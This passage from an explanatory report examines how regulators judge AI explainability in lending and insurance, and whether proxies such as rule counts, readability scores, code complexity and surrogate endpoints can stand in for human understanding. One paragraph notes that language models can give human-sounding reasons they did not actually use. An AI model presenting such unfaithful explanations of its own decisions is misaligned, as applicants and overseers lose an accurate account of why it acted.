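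The Canadian draft became the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. Its issuer, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, had earlier worked with the Global Risk Institute to list four considerations for deciding what level of explainability a system needs: what needs explaining, who the audience is, how material the use is, and how complex the model is. A rule count provides information only about the model's complexity.

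Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, has examined explainability in more depth where a firm had to justify its decisions to clients, investors, employees or auditors. It looked at what drove a system's results and how the system behaved under different conditions, to judge whether the results were plausible and robust. A bank can check these things in a short rule list by working through the rules for a few unusual applicants, but with a neural network it has to run the model many times and infer a pattern.

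However, plausibility can be a misleading test. Some rules on the models that banks use to calculate their capital require results to be "plausible and intuitive". Dutch regulators have warned that AI may produce estimates of credit exposure that aren't intuitive but are more accurate than those of traditional models. A requirement for intuitive results could therefore lead a bank to reject a correct model, or to accept a wrong one because it seems believable. In an experiment with rules about mushrooms, participants found longer rules more believable.

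### Why explanation tools don't settle the matter

A supervisor could let a bank use a complex model as long as the bank provides explanations from a tool such as SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, or LIME, which fits a simple model to variations on a single case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that these explanations can be inaccurate or unstable, and may not hold for a broader population. For example, an explanation that accurately describes a lender's decisions on salaried applicants may be wrong for self-employed applicants.

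They also note that there is no universally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. A bank can score an explanation by deleting inputs, as described earlier, but its supervisor has no agreed standard for judging the score.

Large language models choose each next word partly at random, so the same application can get different answers on different occasions, and an explanation of one answer may not apply to the next. A model can also produce human-sounding reasons that it did not use to reach its answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn against treating an appealing explanation as a record of the model's internal reasoning.

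Their recommendations start with avoiding unnecessary complexity. They suggest supervisors could ask a developer to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs when the inputs vary substantially. This resembles Rudin's advice to train a complex model as a baseline and then try to match it. The comparison would also make a complexity measure more useful, because the supervisor would see what the bank gained from the extra complexity.

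A more controversial proposal is a waiver that would let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. Suppose the lender's twelve rules misjudge 7.9% of applicants and a neural network misjudges 4.9%. The network would make 3,000 fewer mistakes per 100,000 applicants, a benefit to weigh against its opacity. In return, the bank would test the network's stability often, monitor its outputs, and be ready to switch it off quickly.

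Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would restrict these waivers to models with a limited "explainability gap" and consider how risky the use is. They acknowledge that no accepted measure of explainability exists, but their proposal increases the need for a reliable one because supervisors would have to estimate the size of the gap.

They recommend more caution for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. A supervisor could restrict complex models to certain kinds of loans or apply a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. If the standard formula gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million, an 80% floor means the bank must hold €80 million. The floor limits the damage from a model that nobody fully understands, and supervisors can apply it without measuring how well anyone understands the model.

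They add that supervisors will need training to assess what firms submit, because even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand.

### Advice for insurance supervisors

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors advised supervisors in July 2025 to require meaningful explanations of AI results, especially results that affect customers or an insurer's solvency.

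The advice offers insurers several ways to deal with complex models. They could deploy only simple, explainable systems and use complex ones just to challenge and refine traditional models, much as Henckaerts and colleagues used boosted trees to build an insurance-pricing formula. They could also deploy a complex model with a tool such as SHAP or LIME, as long as they recognise the tool's limits. If the risk is high or the tool is inadequate, the advice suggests considering a simpler model. If an insurer can't make a highly complex system explainable enough, it should add and document other protections, such as human oversight.

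The association gives an example of how SHAP might help a customer: "Your premium was influenced primarily by your driving history (40% impact)", followed by vehicle type at 30% and location at 20%. The explanation is short and easy to read, but it doesn't tell the customer how much a different car would save, or whether a speeding conviction mattered more than a claim. The percentages may also be wrong, as some of the estimated Shapley values were in the audit of fraud and credit decisions.

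The association wants explanations to vary with the audience, with more technical detail for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders. A single complexity score for a pricing system therefore couldn't show that the insurer had followed the advice for both groups.

### Three duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The Act isn't meant to cover systems that only apply rules people wrote, so the origin of the lender's twelve rules matters, much as it does in the US guidance.

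The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own credit model is both. Three of the Act's articles deal with understanding AI systems, each for a different group of people.

| Article | Who has the duty | Whom it serves | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | The deployer | Enough transparency to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, with instructions |
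| 14 | Provider | The people who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it |
| 86 | Deployer | A person whom a decision seriously affects | On request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

A complexity measure is most relevant to Article 13 of the EU AI Act. If a provider sells a lender a model made of twelve rules and includes the rules in its instructions, the lender can trace how the model reached an output. Once the lender has the rules, knowing how many there are adds little. For a neural network, the provider has to describe any characteristics of the system that help explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 doesn't require every high-risk system to be simple enough for a person to simulate.

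Article 14 is harder to satisfy with a short model alone, because it requires the system's design to let the person overseeing it stay aware of automation bias. The apartment-price experiments suggest that a lender could give its loan officers a readable model and still make them less likely to catch its mistakes. Evidence for Article 14 should therefore include a test of whether loan officers notice those mistakes.

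The number of rules in a model is almost irrelevant to Article 86. An applicant who asks why a lender refused a loan needs to know which parts of the application counted against them. The lender can begin to answer by citing two missed payments in the past year, but not by saying that its model has twelve rules. Article 86 can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision, if that decision is based on the system's output. It does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right.

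The three articles use terms such as "sufficiently transparent" and "meaningful" without setting a numerical threshold, so the lender, its supervisor and eventually the courts have to decide how much understanding is enough.

Under the original Act, most duties for high-risk systems, including credit scoring, would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for systems such as credit scoring to as late as 2 December 2027, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. The deadline for lenders therefore depends on that amendment.

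### Why the Court rejected both a formula and a bare result

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them automatically. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in the case of the Austrian mobile customer, known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria after the company that made the credit assessment.

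The Court reasoned that people need enough information to check whether the data about them are correct and to challenge a decision they disagree with. A credit score of 412 out of 1,000 doesn't let a customer do either, because the customer can't tell whether it reflects a missed payment, an address or somebody else's debt.

The Court also rejected handing over the algorithm. A complete formula would give customers everything needed to calculate the score, but most couldn't follow it.

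The lender's twelve rules fall somewhere between the two. If all twelve use plain facts such as missed payments and income, a refused applicant might well understand the full list, though the lender would still do better to identify the rule that applied and the facts that triggered it. If one rule refuses applicants with a stability index below 0.4, an applicant who is shown that rule learns that a number was too low but not why, which is the same problem as with the bare score.

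The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming that its method is a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. A more detailed technical explanation could be useful here, because a court might study the full formula, or even measure its complexity, before deciding what the customer should receive.

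### What a technical standard could add

The AI Act's wording is general, which leaves technical standards to provide the detail. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act's high-risk requirements, including transparency. If the Commission cites a finished standard in the Official Journal, the standard becomes harmonised, and systems that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must show compliance another way.

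A standard that covers only transparency under Article 13 creates no presumption of conformity with the human oversight requirements in Article 14. No harmonised standard can create one for Article 86, because the presumption applies to the requirements for the system itself, not to the explanation that a deployer owes an individual. Even if a future standard accepted "at most twelve rules" as proof of transparency, the lender would still have to explain each refusal to any applicant entitled to an explanation.

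Within those limits, a numerical threshold would have a large effect, because the provider of a credit-scoring system normally assesses its own compliance and no outside body checks the system before it goes into use. If the provider could meet part of the standard by counting the model's rules, it might never have to test whether anyone understands them. An authority could challenge the result later, after lenders had already used the model to decide thousands of credit applications.

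ISO/IEC TS 6254, the international specification on explainability, doesn't create this presumption because it isn't a harmonised European standard. A company can still use it as a source of methods and vocabulary. Its definition of explainability depends on the audience, so a developer who relies on it should name the audience and explain why the evidence is relevant to them.

### Turning explanation scores into compliance scores

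Some researchers want to go further and convert properties of explanations into a test of legal compliance. Mahale's threshold for stability is one example.

There is a reasonable case for such tests. Words like "meaningful" are hard for a lender to plan around, and two supervisors may interpret them differently. With a published formula, the lender can check its model before using it, and an outsider can repeat the calculation. The formula could also help a supervisor with few technical staff find the worst explanations among thousands. If reliable metrics existed, refusing to use them would make supervision slower and less consistent without protecting anyone.

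Much depends on how a test combines different properties. Suppose a regulator gives an explanation marks from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, stability and brevity, with higher marks being better, and calculates

compliance score = 0.4 × faithfulness + 0.3 × stability + 0.3 × brevity

The pass mark is 0.7. A developer who blames every refusal on missed payments gets full marks for stability and brevity, which contribute 0.6, so the explanation passes with a faithfulness mark of only 0.25. The regulator could prevent this by setting a separate minimum for faithfulness, so that high marks elsewhere couldn't make up for a false explanation. It would still need to justify that minimum, because the heatmap experiment showed how much the result can depend on the threshold chosen.

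One legal objection is that a right to an explanation belongs to the individual applicant, so a compliance score for the whole system can't prove that a lender gave any particular person the explanation they were owed. Suppose a lender's explanations give the right reasons for 95% of refused applicants. That average may be acceptable evidence about the system as a whole, but among 10,000 refused applicants, 500 would receive wrong reasons.

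Another objection is that after-the-fact explanations don't serve their purpose in adversarial settings, where the parties have different interests. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Bordt and colleagues for this argument. A complex model's decision rarely has only one correct explanation, so a company can choose among several. If a lender's explanation tool gives both "missed payments" and "postcode" as defensible reasons for a refusal, the lender has an incentive to report missed payments. A high stability score wouldn't reveal that choice, because the lender could make the same one every time.

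Mahale's approach partly addresses this problem by counting how many defensible analyses agree, which makes it harder to report an unusual result as the only one. But someone has to decide which analyses are defensible. If the lender decides, it could raise the agreement rate without changing its model by excluding the analyses that point to postcode. For the test to be credible, a regulator or another independent body would have to fix the list before the lender saw the results.

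## Proxies that rules already accept: readability scores and code complexity

Since the 1970s, US insurance regulators have used a published formula to judge whether a text is readable. In most states, an insurer has to show that at least some of its policies reach a minimum score on the Flesch reading ease test. The score is calculated only from counts of words, sentences and syllables, so nobody has to check whether customers understand the policy. Engineers who write safety-critical software use similar counts to keep their code simple.

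### How a policy comes to be "deemed readable"

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) writes model laws that states can adopt. Its *Life and Health Insurance Policy Language Simplification Model Act* (1995), which dates from 1978, requires policies to have a readability score of at least 40 (higher scores mean easier text). States can choose their own minimum. Florida Statutes' *Readable language in insurance policies* (2018) sets it at 45, and Maine Legislature's *Minimum policy language simplification standards* (2023) sets it at 50. According to NAIC's *Readability Requirements* (2025), Alabama, Idaho and Illinois have no such rule.

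In Florida, an insurance policy is "deemed readable" if it meets six conditions. One is the readability score. Four others concern layout, headings, emphasis and a table of contents. An official can check these five by looking and counting. The sixth, that the policy avoids unnecessarily long, complicated or obscure wording, takes judgement. None of the six depends on whether policyholders understand the policy.

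California requires insurers to report the readability score when they file individual disability policies, but the NAIC's summary lists no minimum. A separate provision forbids the state's commissioner to approve a disability policy that is unintelligible, ambiguous or likely to mislead. The commissioner can consider the score but must still judge whether the policy meets that standard.

### Working the Flesch formula

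The model act, Florida and Maine all use the same calculation:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Take a policy that averages 25 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word. Its score is 206.835 − 25.375 − 143.82, or about 37.6, which fails in all three. If the insurer keeps the same vocabulary, it can pass by shortening its sentences:

| Minimum score | Longest average sentence at 1.7 syllables per word |
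|---|---|
| 40 (model act) | 22.7 words |
| 45 (Florida) | 17.7 words |
| 50 (Maine) | 12.8 words |

The insurer may not have to change any words to pass, because all three versions count a group of words ending in a semicolon or colon as a sentence. If the insurer replaces a comma in the middle of each 25-word sentence with a semicolon, the average sentence length falls to 12.5 words and the score rises to 50.3, which is enough to pass even in Maine.

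The calculation also leaves out any word the policy defines. Suppose five of every 100 words in the original policy are "deductible", which has four syllables. Once the policy defines that word, the insurer can drop it from the count, and the score rises from 37.6 to 49.1. The reader still meets "deductible" as often and now has a definition to look up. The definition may well help, but the score would rise by the same amount if the definition were incomprehensible.

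### Safeguards around the score

The model act specifies the scoring method in detail, so that two people who score the same policy should get nearly the same score. They must analyse the whole text if it has 10,000 words or fewer, and may use two 200-word samples per page if it is longer. A hyphenated word counts as one word. If a dictionary gives two equally acceptable pronunciations, the insurer may use the one with fewer syllables.

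An officer of the insurer must sign a certificate stating that the policy meets the minimum reading score, or that it scores lower but should be approved anyway. The commissioner can demand more information to verify the certificate. An insurer can use a different reading test if the commissioner has approved it as giving comparable results.

Finally, the commissioner can accept a lower score for any of three reasons: the lower score reflects the policy's readability more accurately, the type of policy warrants it, or the law required some of the wording. The first reason implies that the formula is sometimes wrong. But while the model act lets a commissioner accept a clear policy that scores 38, it gives no matching power to reject a confusing one that scores 42.

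Some states apply similar rules to lending. The Conversation's *If small print terms and conditions require a PhD to read* reports that consumer banking contracts in Texas must meet a limit on the Flesch-Kincaid score, which converts the same counts into a US school grade. Texas also specifies Microsoft Word as the software for calculating the score. South Carolina's limit for loan contracts is seventh grade.

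### What homeowners understood after reading the policy

Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026), in *Read But Not Understood?*, tested whether people understand homeowners insurance better when they can read the relevant part of the policy. They gave 2,440 US homeowners descriptions of losses and asked whether a typical policy would cover those losses. Some participants relied on what they already knew, while others saw a short excerpt from the most common US homeowners policy form, with instructions that emphasised careful reading.

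| Loss | Covered? | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake damages the home | No | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| Earthquake starts a fire | Yes | 62.0% | 37.1% |
| Slip and fall, first case | No | 47.9% | 63.6% |
| Slip and fall, second case | Yes | 52.3% | 65.7% |
| Deck collapse, first case | No | 39.0% | 20.2% |
| Deck collapse, second case | No | 58.8% | 59.8% |
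| Electrical fire | Yes | 53.0% | 20.7% |

Reading the policy helped in three cases, made no real difference in one, and left people less accurate in the other three. It also tended to make them more confident. In the first deck case, the share who were very or extremely confident rose from 31.6% to 56.9%, while the share who were right fell by almost half.

The earthquake excerpt suggests how this can happen. It covers physical damage to the home, excludes damage caused by earthquakes, then restores coverage for a fire that an earthquake starts. Someone who stops reading after the exclusion would wrongly conclude that the fire isn't covered. Schwarcz and colleagues think partial reading or partial understanding best explains the pattern across the cases, though they call this speculative.

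The Flesch formula can't detect this problem because it uses only the total numbers of words, sentences and syllables. Moving the exception about fire to the top of the section wouldn't change these totals, and neither would shuffling the words within each sentence until the policy made no sense.

The experiment compared policy text with no text, not high-scoring text with low-scoring text, so it does not directly test the formula. It is still relevant because several states, including Florida, require a minimum Flesch score for homeowners policies, and these minimums have not prevented a widely used form from misleading people who read it.

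### Whether better scores mean better understanding

More direct evidence comes from a 2019 study by Conklin, Hyde and Parente, which Schwarcz and colleagues summarise. It found no correlation between the readability scores of travel insurance policies and how well participants understood them. But the policies' scores may have been too similar for a correlation to show up, as could happen if all the policies were hard to read.

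Rewriting a contract in plain language can make it easier to understand. In a 1994 study by Masson and Waldron, students and clerical staff answered questions about excerpts from a mortgage, a bank loan and other contracts. Even the best-performing group got only about half the questions right with the original wording and about two-thirds right with a simplified version. But a good rewrite changes much more than the word and sentence lengths that readability scores measure, so the study doesn't show that a better score caused the improvement.

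Trafton (2022) describes MIT research which found that long definitions in the middle of a sentence impaired comprehension more than any other feature studied. Lawyers often write such sentences, which make the reader hold the first half in mind until the second half arrives. The Flesch formula penalises such a sentence for its length, but would give the same score to an equally long sentence with the definition at the end.

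Sources also disagree about how hard contracts are to read. At a 2010 NAIC hearing, covered in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Takes on Readability of Insurance Policies* (2010), a Rhode Island official testified that 34 states used Flesch minimums of 40 to 50. The official equated these with 13th- to 10th-grade reading levels, two to five grades above the average American adult. However, Arbel's *The Readability of Contracts* (2024), an analysis of 2 million contracts, disputes the claim that most adults can't read them. If the scores are unreliable, they can't establish that there is a readability crisis or that a particular policy is clear.

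### How regulators and consumer advocates responded

Regulators have known for years that policies that pass readability tests can still be hard to follow. At the 2010 hearing, Maryland's acting insurance commissioner said that the department's own staff had struggled to understand the water-damage provisions of homeowners policies. A 2019 column in Insurance Journal complained that readability rules hadn't made policies more readable, and noted that Florida's section on readable language scored 50.

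In August 2025, Bach, Cude and colleagues told regulators about the homeowner experiment before its publication (*Presentation on Why the Advice to "Read Your Policy" Is Not Effective*, 2025). They asked for stronger readability laws, plain-language summaries and tools for comparing coverage. According to the NAIC's minutes (2025), a regulator then asked how readability differs from understandability. Cude replied that the main focus was readability, including how a policy is organised and formatted, and that states don't mandate organisation or formatting. Some states do in part; Florida, for example, has rules on headings and spacing. Washington's commissioner, who supports plain language, raised insurers' concern that requiring it would lead to more lawsuits.

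The NAIC now has a working group on the subject. NAIC's *Property and Casualty Insurance (C) Committee* lists the group's first task for 2026 as helping consumers understand what policies contain and how they differ between insurers. Raising the minimum score alone would be a poor way to do this. Schwarcz and colleagues include stricter readability standards among their possible reforms, but doubt that small changes would achieve much.

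Schwarcz and colleagues also suggest testing the wording on people. Courts could refuse to enforce a term if a survey showed that typical consumers didn't understand it, and insurers could protect themselves by running such surveys first. The US Food and Drug Administration already expects companies that sell nonprescription drugs to test whether consumers understand the proposed label. Surveys cost more than counting syllables, and they acknowledge that a company could design one to get the answer it wants.

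### Cyclomatic complexity and the limits on safety software

Programmers have to understand code well enough to change it without breaking it. In *A Complexity Measure* (1976), Thomas McCabe proposed a count called cyclomatic complexity. Draw a function (a named block of code that does one job) as a diagram with N boxes, joined by E arrows that show where the program can go next. Its complexity is

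M = E − N + 2

A function with a single rule, "refuse if the applicant missed two payments", has three boxes: the check, the refusal and the end. Arrows run from the check to the refusal, from the check straight to the end, and from the refusal to the end. With three arrows and three boxes, M = 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. In ordinary code, M is one more than the number of yes/no checks, so a function containing the lender's twelve one-condition rules has a complexity of 13.

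McCabe suggested 10 as a reasonable but not magical upper limit. The lender's code would exceed it, but the lender could move six of the rules into a second function, giving each function a complexity of 7. The split may help a reader if one function covers payment history and the other covers income. Dividing the rules at random probably wouldn't help, but would produce the same scores.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, is more flexible. Its 2018 edition includes enforcing low complexity among the topics that a company's coding guidelines should cover, and highly recommends it at all four safety levels. It sets no universal numerical limit and states that low complexity may have to be balanced against other requirements. A carmaker therefore has to choose a limit and be ready to defend it to an assessor. Low complexity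 is only one of many recommendations, which include reviews and tests of the software itself.

Cyclomatic complexity is useful for testing software, whether or not it predicts how well people understand the code. It is the number of independent paths through a function, so engineers can use it to estimate how many test cases they need. A function with thirteen paths needs more tests than one with two, no matter who reads the code.

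### Testing code metrics on programmers

Cyclomatic complexity has much weaker support as a measure of how well people understand code. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2021), Scalabrino and colleagues collected 444 evaluations from 63 developers, who read Java code and answered questions about it. They compared the results with 121 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, measures of readability and the developers' experience. None of the metrics captured how well developers understood the code. Combining several metrics helped somewhat, but not enough for practical use.

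Trockman and colleagues (2018) reanalysed an earlier, smaller version of the data and were more optimistic. They found small but statistically significant correlations between understanding and some features of the code and its documentation, and argued that a useful combined metric might be possible with more data.

Cyclomatic complexity ignores nesting. Suppose one function makes three checks one after another, and a second function puts each check inside the previous one, so that the third runs only if the first two succeed. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, although the reader of the second has to keep more in mind. The software company SonarSource designed a newer metric, cognitive complexity, to reflect this difference. Each check adds one point, plus another for every level of nesting around it, so the first function scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the second scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

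Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) tested cognitive complexity using data from ten earlier experiments, with about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code. People took longer to understand code with higher scores and rated it as harder. Results were mixed for the correctness of their answers and for physiological measures such as brain activity.

This result resembles those of the experiments with alien diets and medicines, in which longer explanations slowed people down but had little effect on their accuracy. It is reasonable evidence that cognitive complexity can help estimate how long a code review will take, but poor evidence that a reviewer who finishes has understood the code. That understanding matters more when the code controls a car's brakes.

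### Why the same approach is harder with AI models

Rule-makers had good practical reasons to accept these counts. A computer can produce them in seconds, two people who follow the same method get the same result, and an outsider can check that result using only the text or the code. A company can also find out whether it passes before submitting anything. But the counts provide no direct evidence about readers, and the homeowner experiment shows how much can go unnoticed without it.

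A list of twelve rules shares most of these practical advantages if the lender publishes all of it, but a neural network does not. The code that runs a large network can be a short loop that repeats the same arithmetic for each layer. Such a loop has a cyclomatic complexity of 2, while the lender's twelve rules score 13. The network rates as far simpler because cyclomatic complexity doesn't count the billions of learned numbers that its behaviour depends on.

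Developers can instead measure the size of a circuit inside the network, but Mahale found that the result depends heavily on the analyst's settings, so they lose repeatability. A standard could fix those settings, much as the model act fixes what counts as a sentence. But it is much harder for a regulator to judge how the method of disabling part of a network affects the measured circuit size than to see how a semicolon affects a Flesch score.

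A model's complexity is also harder for outsiders to check than a policy's readability. A policyholder who doubts an insurer's certificate can count the words in the policy, but a refused applicant usually has no copy of the credit model, and even the lender may not have the formula behind an index it bought from a vendor.

Insurance law also gives policyholders some protection when a policy scores 50 but is still confusing. Courts generally interpret an ambiguous term against the insurer that wrote it, which can cost the insurer money. This rule can't help an applicant whom a lender refused because of a stability index of 0.38. The number has no second meaning for a court to adopt, so the applicant needs some other way to challenge the decision.

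## Tests a proxy would have to pass to be accepted

An insurer can meet a readability law without showing that any policyholder understands the policy, but a drug company that wants to rely on a proxy has more to prove. A cancer trial that measures survival can take years, so a company may instead measure whether tumours shrink. Tumour shrinkage is then a surrogate endpoint, which regulators accept in place of the outcome patients care about. Statisticians have spent decades working out when to trust surrogate endpoints, and most of their tests also apply to a count of a model's rules.

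### Why a correlate can fail as a surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for surrogate endpoints. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, applies them as four conditions:

- the treatment improves the outcome;
- the treatment improves the marker;
- the marker and the outcome are correlated;
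- after the analysis adjusts for the marker, the treatment has no significant remaining effect on the outcome.

The idea behind the last condition is that

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the outcome, S is the marker, and Z is whether the patient received the treatment. If two patients' tumours shrank equally, they should have the same chance of survival whether or not they took the drug.

Suppose that 60% of patients whose tumours shrink survive for two years, compared with 30% of other patients, and that a drug raises the share of patients whose tumours shrink from 20% to 50%. If the drug affects survival in no other way, two-year survival rises from 36% to 45%. But suppose the drug also damages the heart, which lowers survival by 12 percentage points in both groups. Survival among treated patients is then 33%, lower than the 36% without the drug, even though the drug still shrinks tumours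 and patients whose tumours shrink are still more likely to survive. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) cite flecainide and encainide, two heart drugs that reduced minor arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats) but increased deaths. They stress that surrogacy requires much more than a strong association, because the marker has to capture the changes that the treatment causes in the outcome.

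When the proxy is a count of rules, the treatment is whatever the developer does to shorten the model, and the outcome is how well people understand it. A lender can improve the count by packing twelve rules into two, but the new definitions can make the model harder to understand, a side effect like the invented drug's damage to the heart.

*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's criteria also don't account for common causes of the marker and the outcome. For example, a careful developer may write fewer rules and also choose plainer inputs. Models with fewer rules would then be easier to understand on average, even if that were due entirely to the plainer inputs.

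The last condition is hard to check in a single trial. If the treatment's remaining effect isn't statistically significant, either there is no remaining effect or the trial may be too small to detect one. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* lists this lack of statistical power as one of the main difficulties, and describes how researchers turned to data from many trials.

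### Comparing effects across trials

With many trials, researchers can ask whether the treatments that improved the marker most also improved the outcome most. For each trial they estimate the treatment's effect on the marker and its effect on the outcome, then calculate

R² = (correlation between the two effects across trials)²

Statisticians use the term "trial-level surrogacy" for how well a treatment's effect on a marker predicts its effect on survival across trials. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no linear relationship. The two effects can be unrelated even when patients with better markers live longer, because healthier patients may respond better to any drug and also live longer without one.

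To test rule count as a proxy, a developer would change a model and measure the effect on people's understanding. Suppose thirty lenders shorten their models by different amounts, and loan officers predict each model's decisions before and after. A supervisor could then see whether larger cuts led to larger gains in accuracy. The experiments with alien diets were close to such a trial because researchers deliberately varied the length of the rules, but they covered only a few kinds of change, in rules that no bank uses.

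A proxy may also work better for some groups than for others. Li and Wei (2026), in *SurroPilot*, warn that a marker can predict benefit well for some patients and poorly for others. Similarly, a rule count might reliably indicate how well validators understand a model but not how well applicants do.

### Approving first and confirming later

Regulators don't always wait for this evidence. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions with unmet needs. A company can get approval based on a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but must then run trials to confirm that benefit.

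According to Li and Wei, the FDA has withdrawn accelerated approval for 31 cancer drugs (25 of them since 2020) and nine drugs for other conditions. These withdrawals show that confirmation is more than a formality, though calculating a failure rate would also require the number of approvals granted. In draft guidance issued between 2023 and 2025, the FDA asked for stronger evidence and said it expected confirmatory trials to be under way when it approves a drug.

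A financial supervisor could similarly accept a rule count provisionally, as long as the lender had already started a test with people. But the case is weaker than it is for drugs. Drug regulators accept surrogates partly because measuring survival takes years, whereas loan officers can complete a forward-simulation test in an afternoon. A very ill patient may also have no other treatment, while a lender can usually keep its old model for another month.

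Some surrogates need less proof because they are close to the thing they replace. Dean and colleagues consider surrogacy satisfied when AI simply automates the collection of an endpoint. They mention AIM-MASH, an AI tool accepted by the FDA for use in trials, which assesses a liver disease from tissue samples. The equivalent for interpretability would be a program that reproduces the judgements of human testers, as SemanticLens did for sets of pictures. A count of rules is much further from what it replaces, so it would need more proof.

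### The FDA's framework for AI evidence

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a way to decide how much evidence an AI model needs. It is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company works through seven steps:

1. Define the question that the AI model will help to answer.
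2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and scope and whether other evidence will also inform the answer.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

The risk in step 3 depends on the model's influence, which is how much its output counts relative to other evidence, and on the consequences of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a potentially life-threatening side effect. The risk is high because the model's influence and the consequences are both high. In the other, a model uses images to check whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A mistake could still be serious,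 but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the risk is medium. The FDA expects stricter performance criteria for high-risk models than for low-risk ones.

The framework is about whether a model's output is credible, not whether people understand the model, and it sets no numerical thresholds. El Filali and Bedar (2026) find in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that EU and US rules more generally also require evaluation but leave the methods to industry. The draft isn't binding. Bilodeau (2026) reported in July, in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain.

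A financial supervisor could still use the same reasoning, with the rule count in place of the AI model. If the supervisor uses the count only to decide which credit models to examine first, the count has little influence. If the count is the only evidence that loan officers can oversee a model that refuses mortgages, it has a lot of influence and an error would have serious consequences. The same count could therefore be adequate evidence for the first use but not the second.

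### Trial-level surrogacy for language-model evaluations

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), a researcher at Spotify, applies the trial-level test to AI products. Schultzberg asks when a company can release a change after an offline evaluation alone, without an A/B test in which a random share of real users gets the new version. Companies usually validate an evaluation by checking that it agrees with human judgements of individual outputs, or that it ranks whole models as people do. Neither check shows that a change that raises the evaluation score will also improve results for users.

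Schultzberg proves that Prentice's condition can hold within every experiment while the effects on the evaluation reveal nothing about the effects on users across experiments. The reverse is also possible. The company therefore needs a record of comparable past changes, with both effects measured for each. It can then release a new change that raised the evaluation score by x if

P(effect on users ≤ 0 | x) ≤ α

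where α is the risk it will tolerate. It drops the change if the probability of a positive effect is at most α, and runs an A/B test in all other cases.

Measurement noise makes the relationship between the two effects look weaker than it is, so Schultzberg subtracts an estimate of the noise. In an illustration with made-up figures, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.24 in the raw data. With α at 10%, the company would release changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points and drop those that lower it by at least 3.02. Even with a fairly strong surrogate, the other 80% of changes would need an A/B test.

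Schultzberg then tried the method on 183 real headline changes from Upworthy, a website that tested alternative headlines for the same article on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The corrected R² was only 0.023. A headline change would have had to raise the clarity rating by 134 points on a 100-point scale to be released without a test, so under this method all 183 changes needed an A/B test.

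This is weak evidence against evaluations in general, because clarity and clicks are different goals, and a vague headline may get more clicks by making readers curious. But the method did what a regulator would want by calling for direct tests, instead of approving changes by default, when the proxy had little predictive value.

Mixing different kinds of change can make a useless proxy look good. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes where R² is 0 within each group but 0.81 when they are combined. A standards body could make this mistake by pooling scorecards with neural networks, because scorecards might be both smaller and better understood even if size made no difference within either group.

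Using a language model in place of human testers can introduce another error. In Schultzberg's example, a judge that is three percentage points less likely to recognise good answers from the new version makes a true improvement of 2 points look like a loss of 0.25 points. Evaluating more answers doesn't remove this bias.

### Four tests of construct validity

A regulator can ask whether a number measures the right concept before asking whether it predicts an outcome. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers who take a convenient number, such as the distance between two texts' numerical representations, and call it "novelty" or "creativity" without enough validation. Calling the total length of a model's rules an "interpretability index" is similar.

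Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes the main kinds of evidence for it, and the table below applies them to a count of rules.

| Test | Question about the rule count | Study needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the concept | Does the count reflect everything that makes a model hard to understand? | Record where loan officers and validators get stuck on many models, and check whether those obstacles raise the count |
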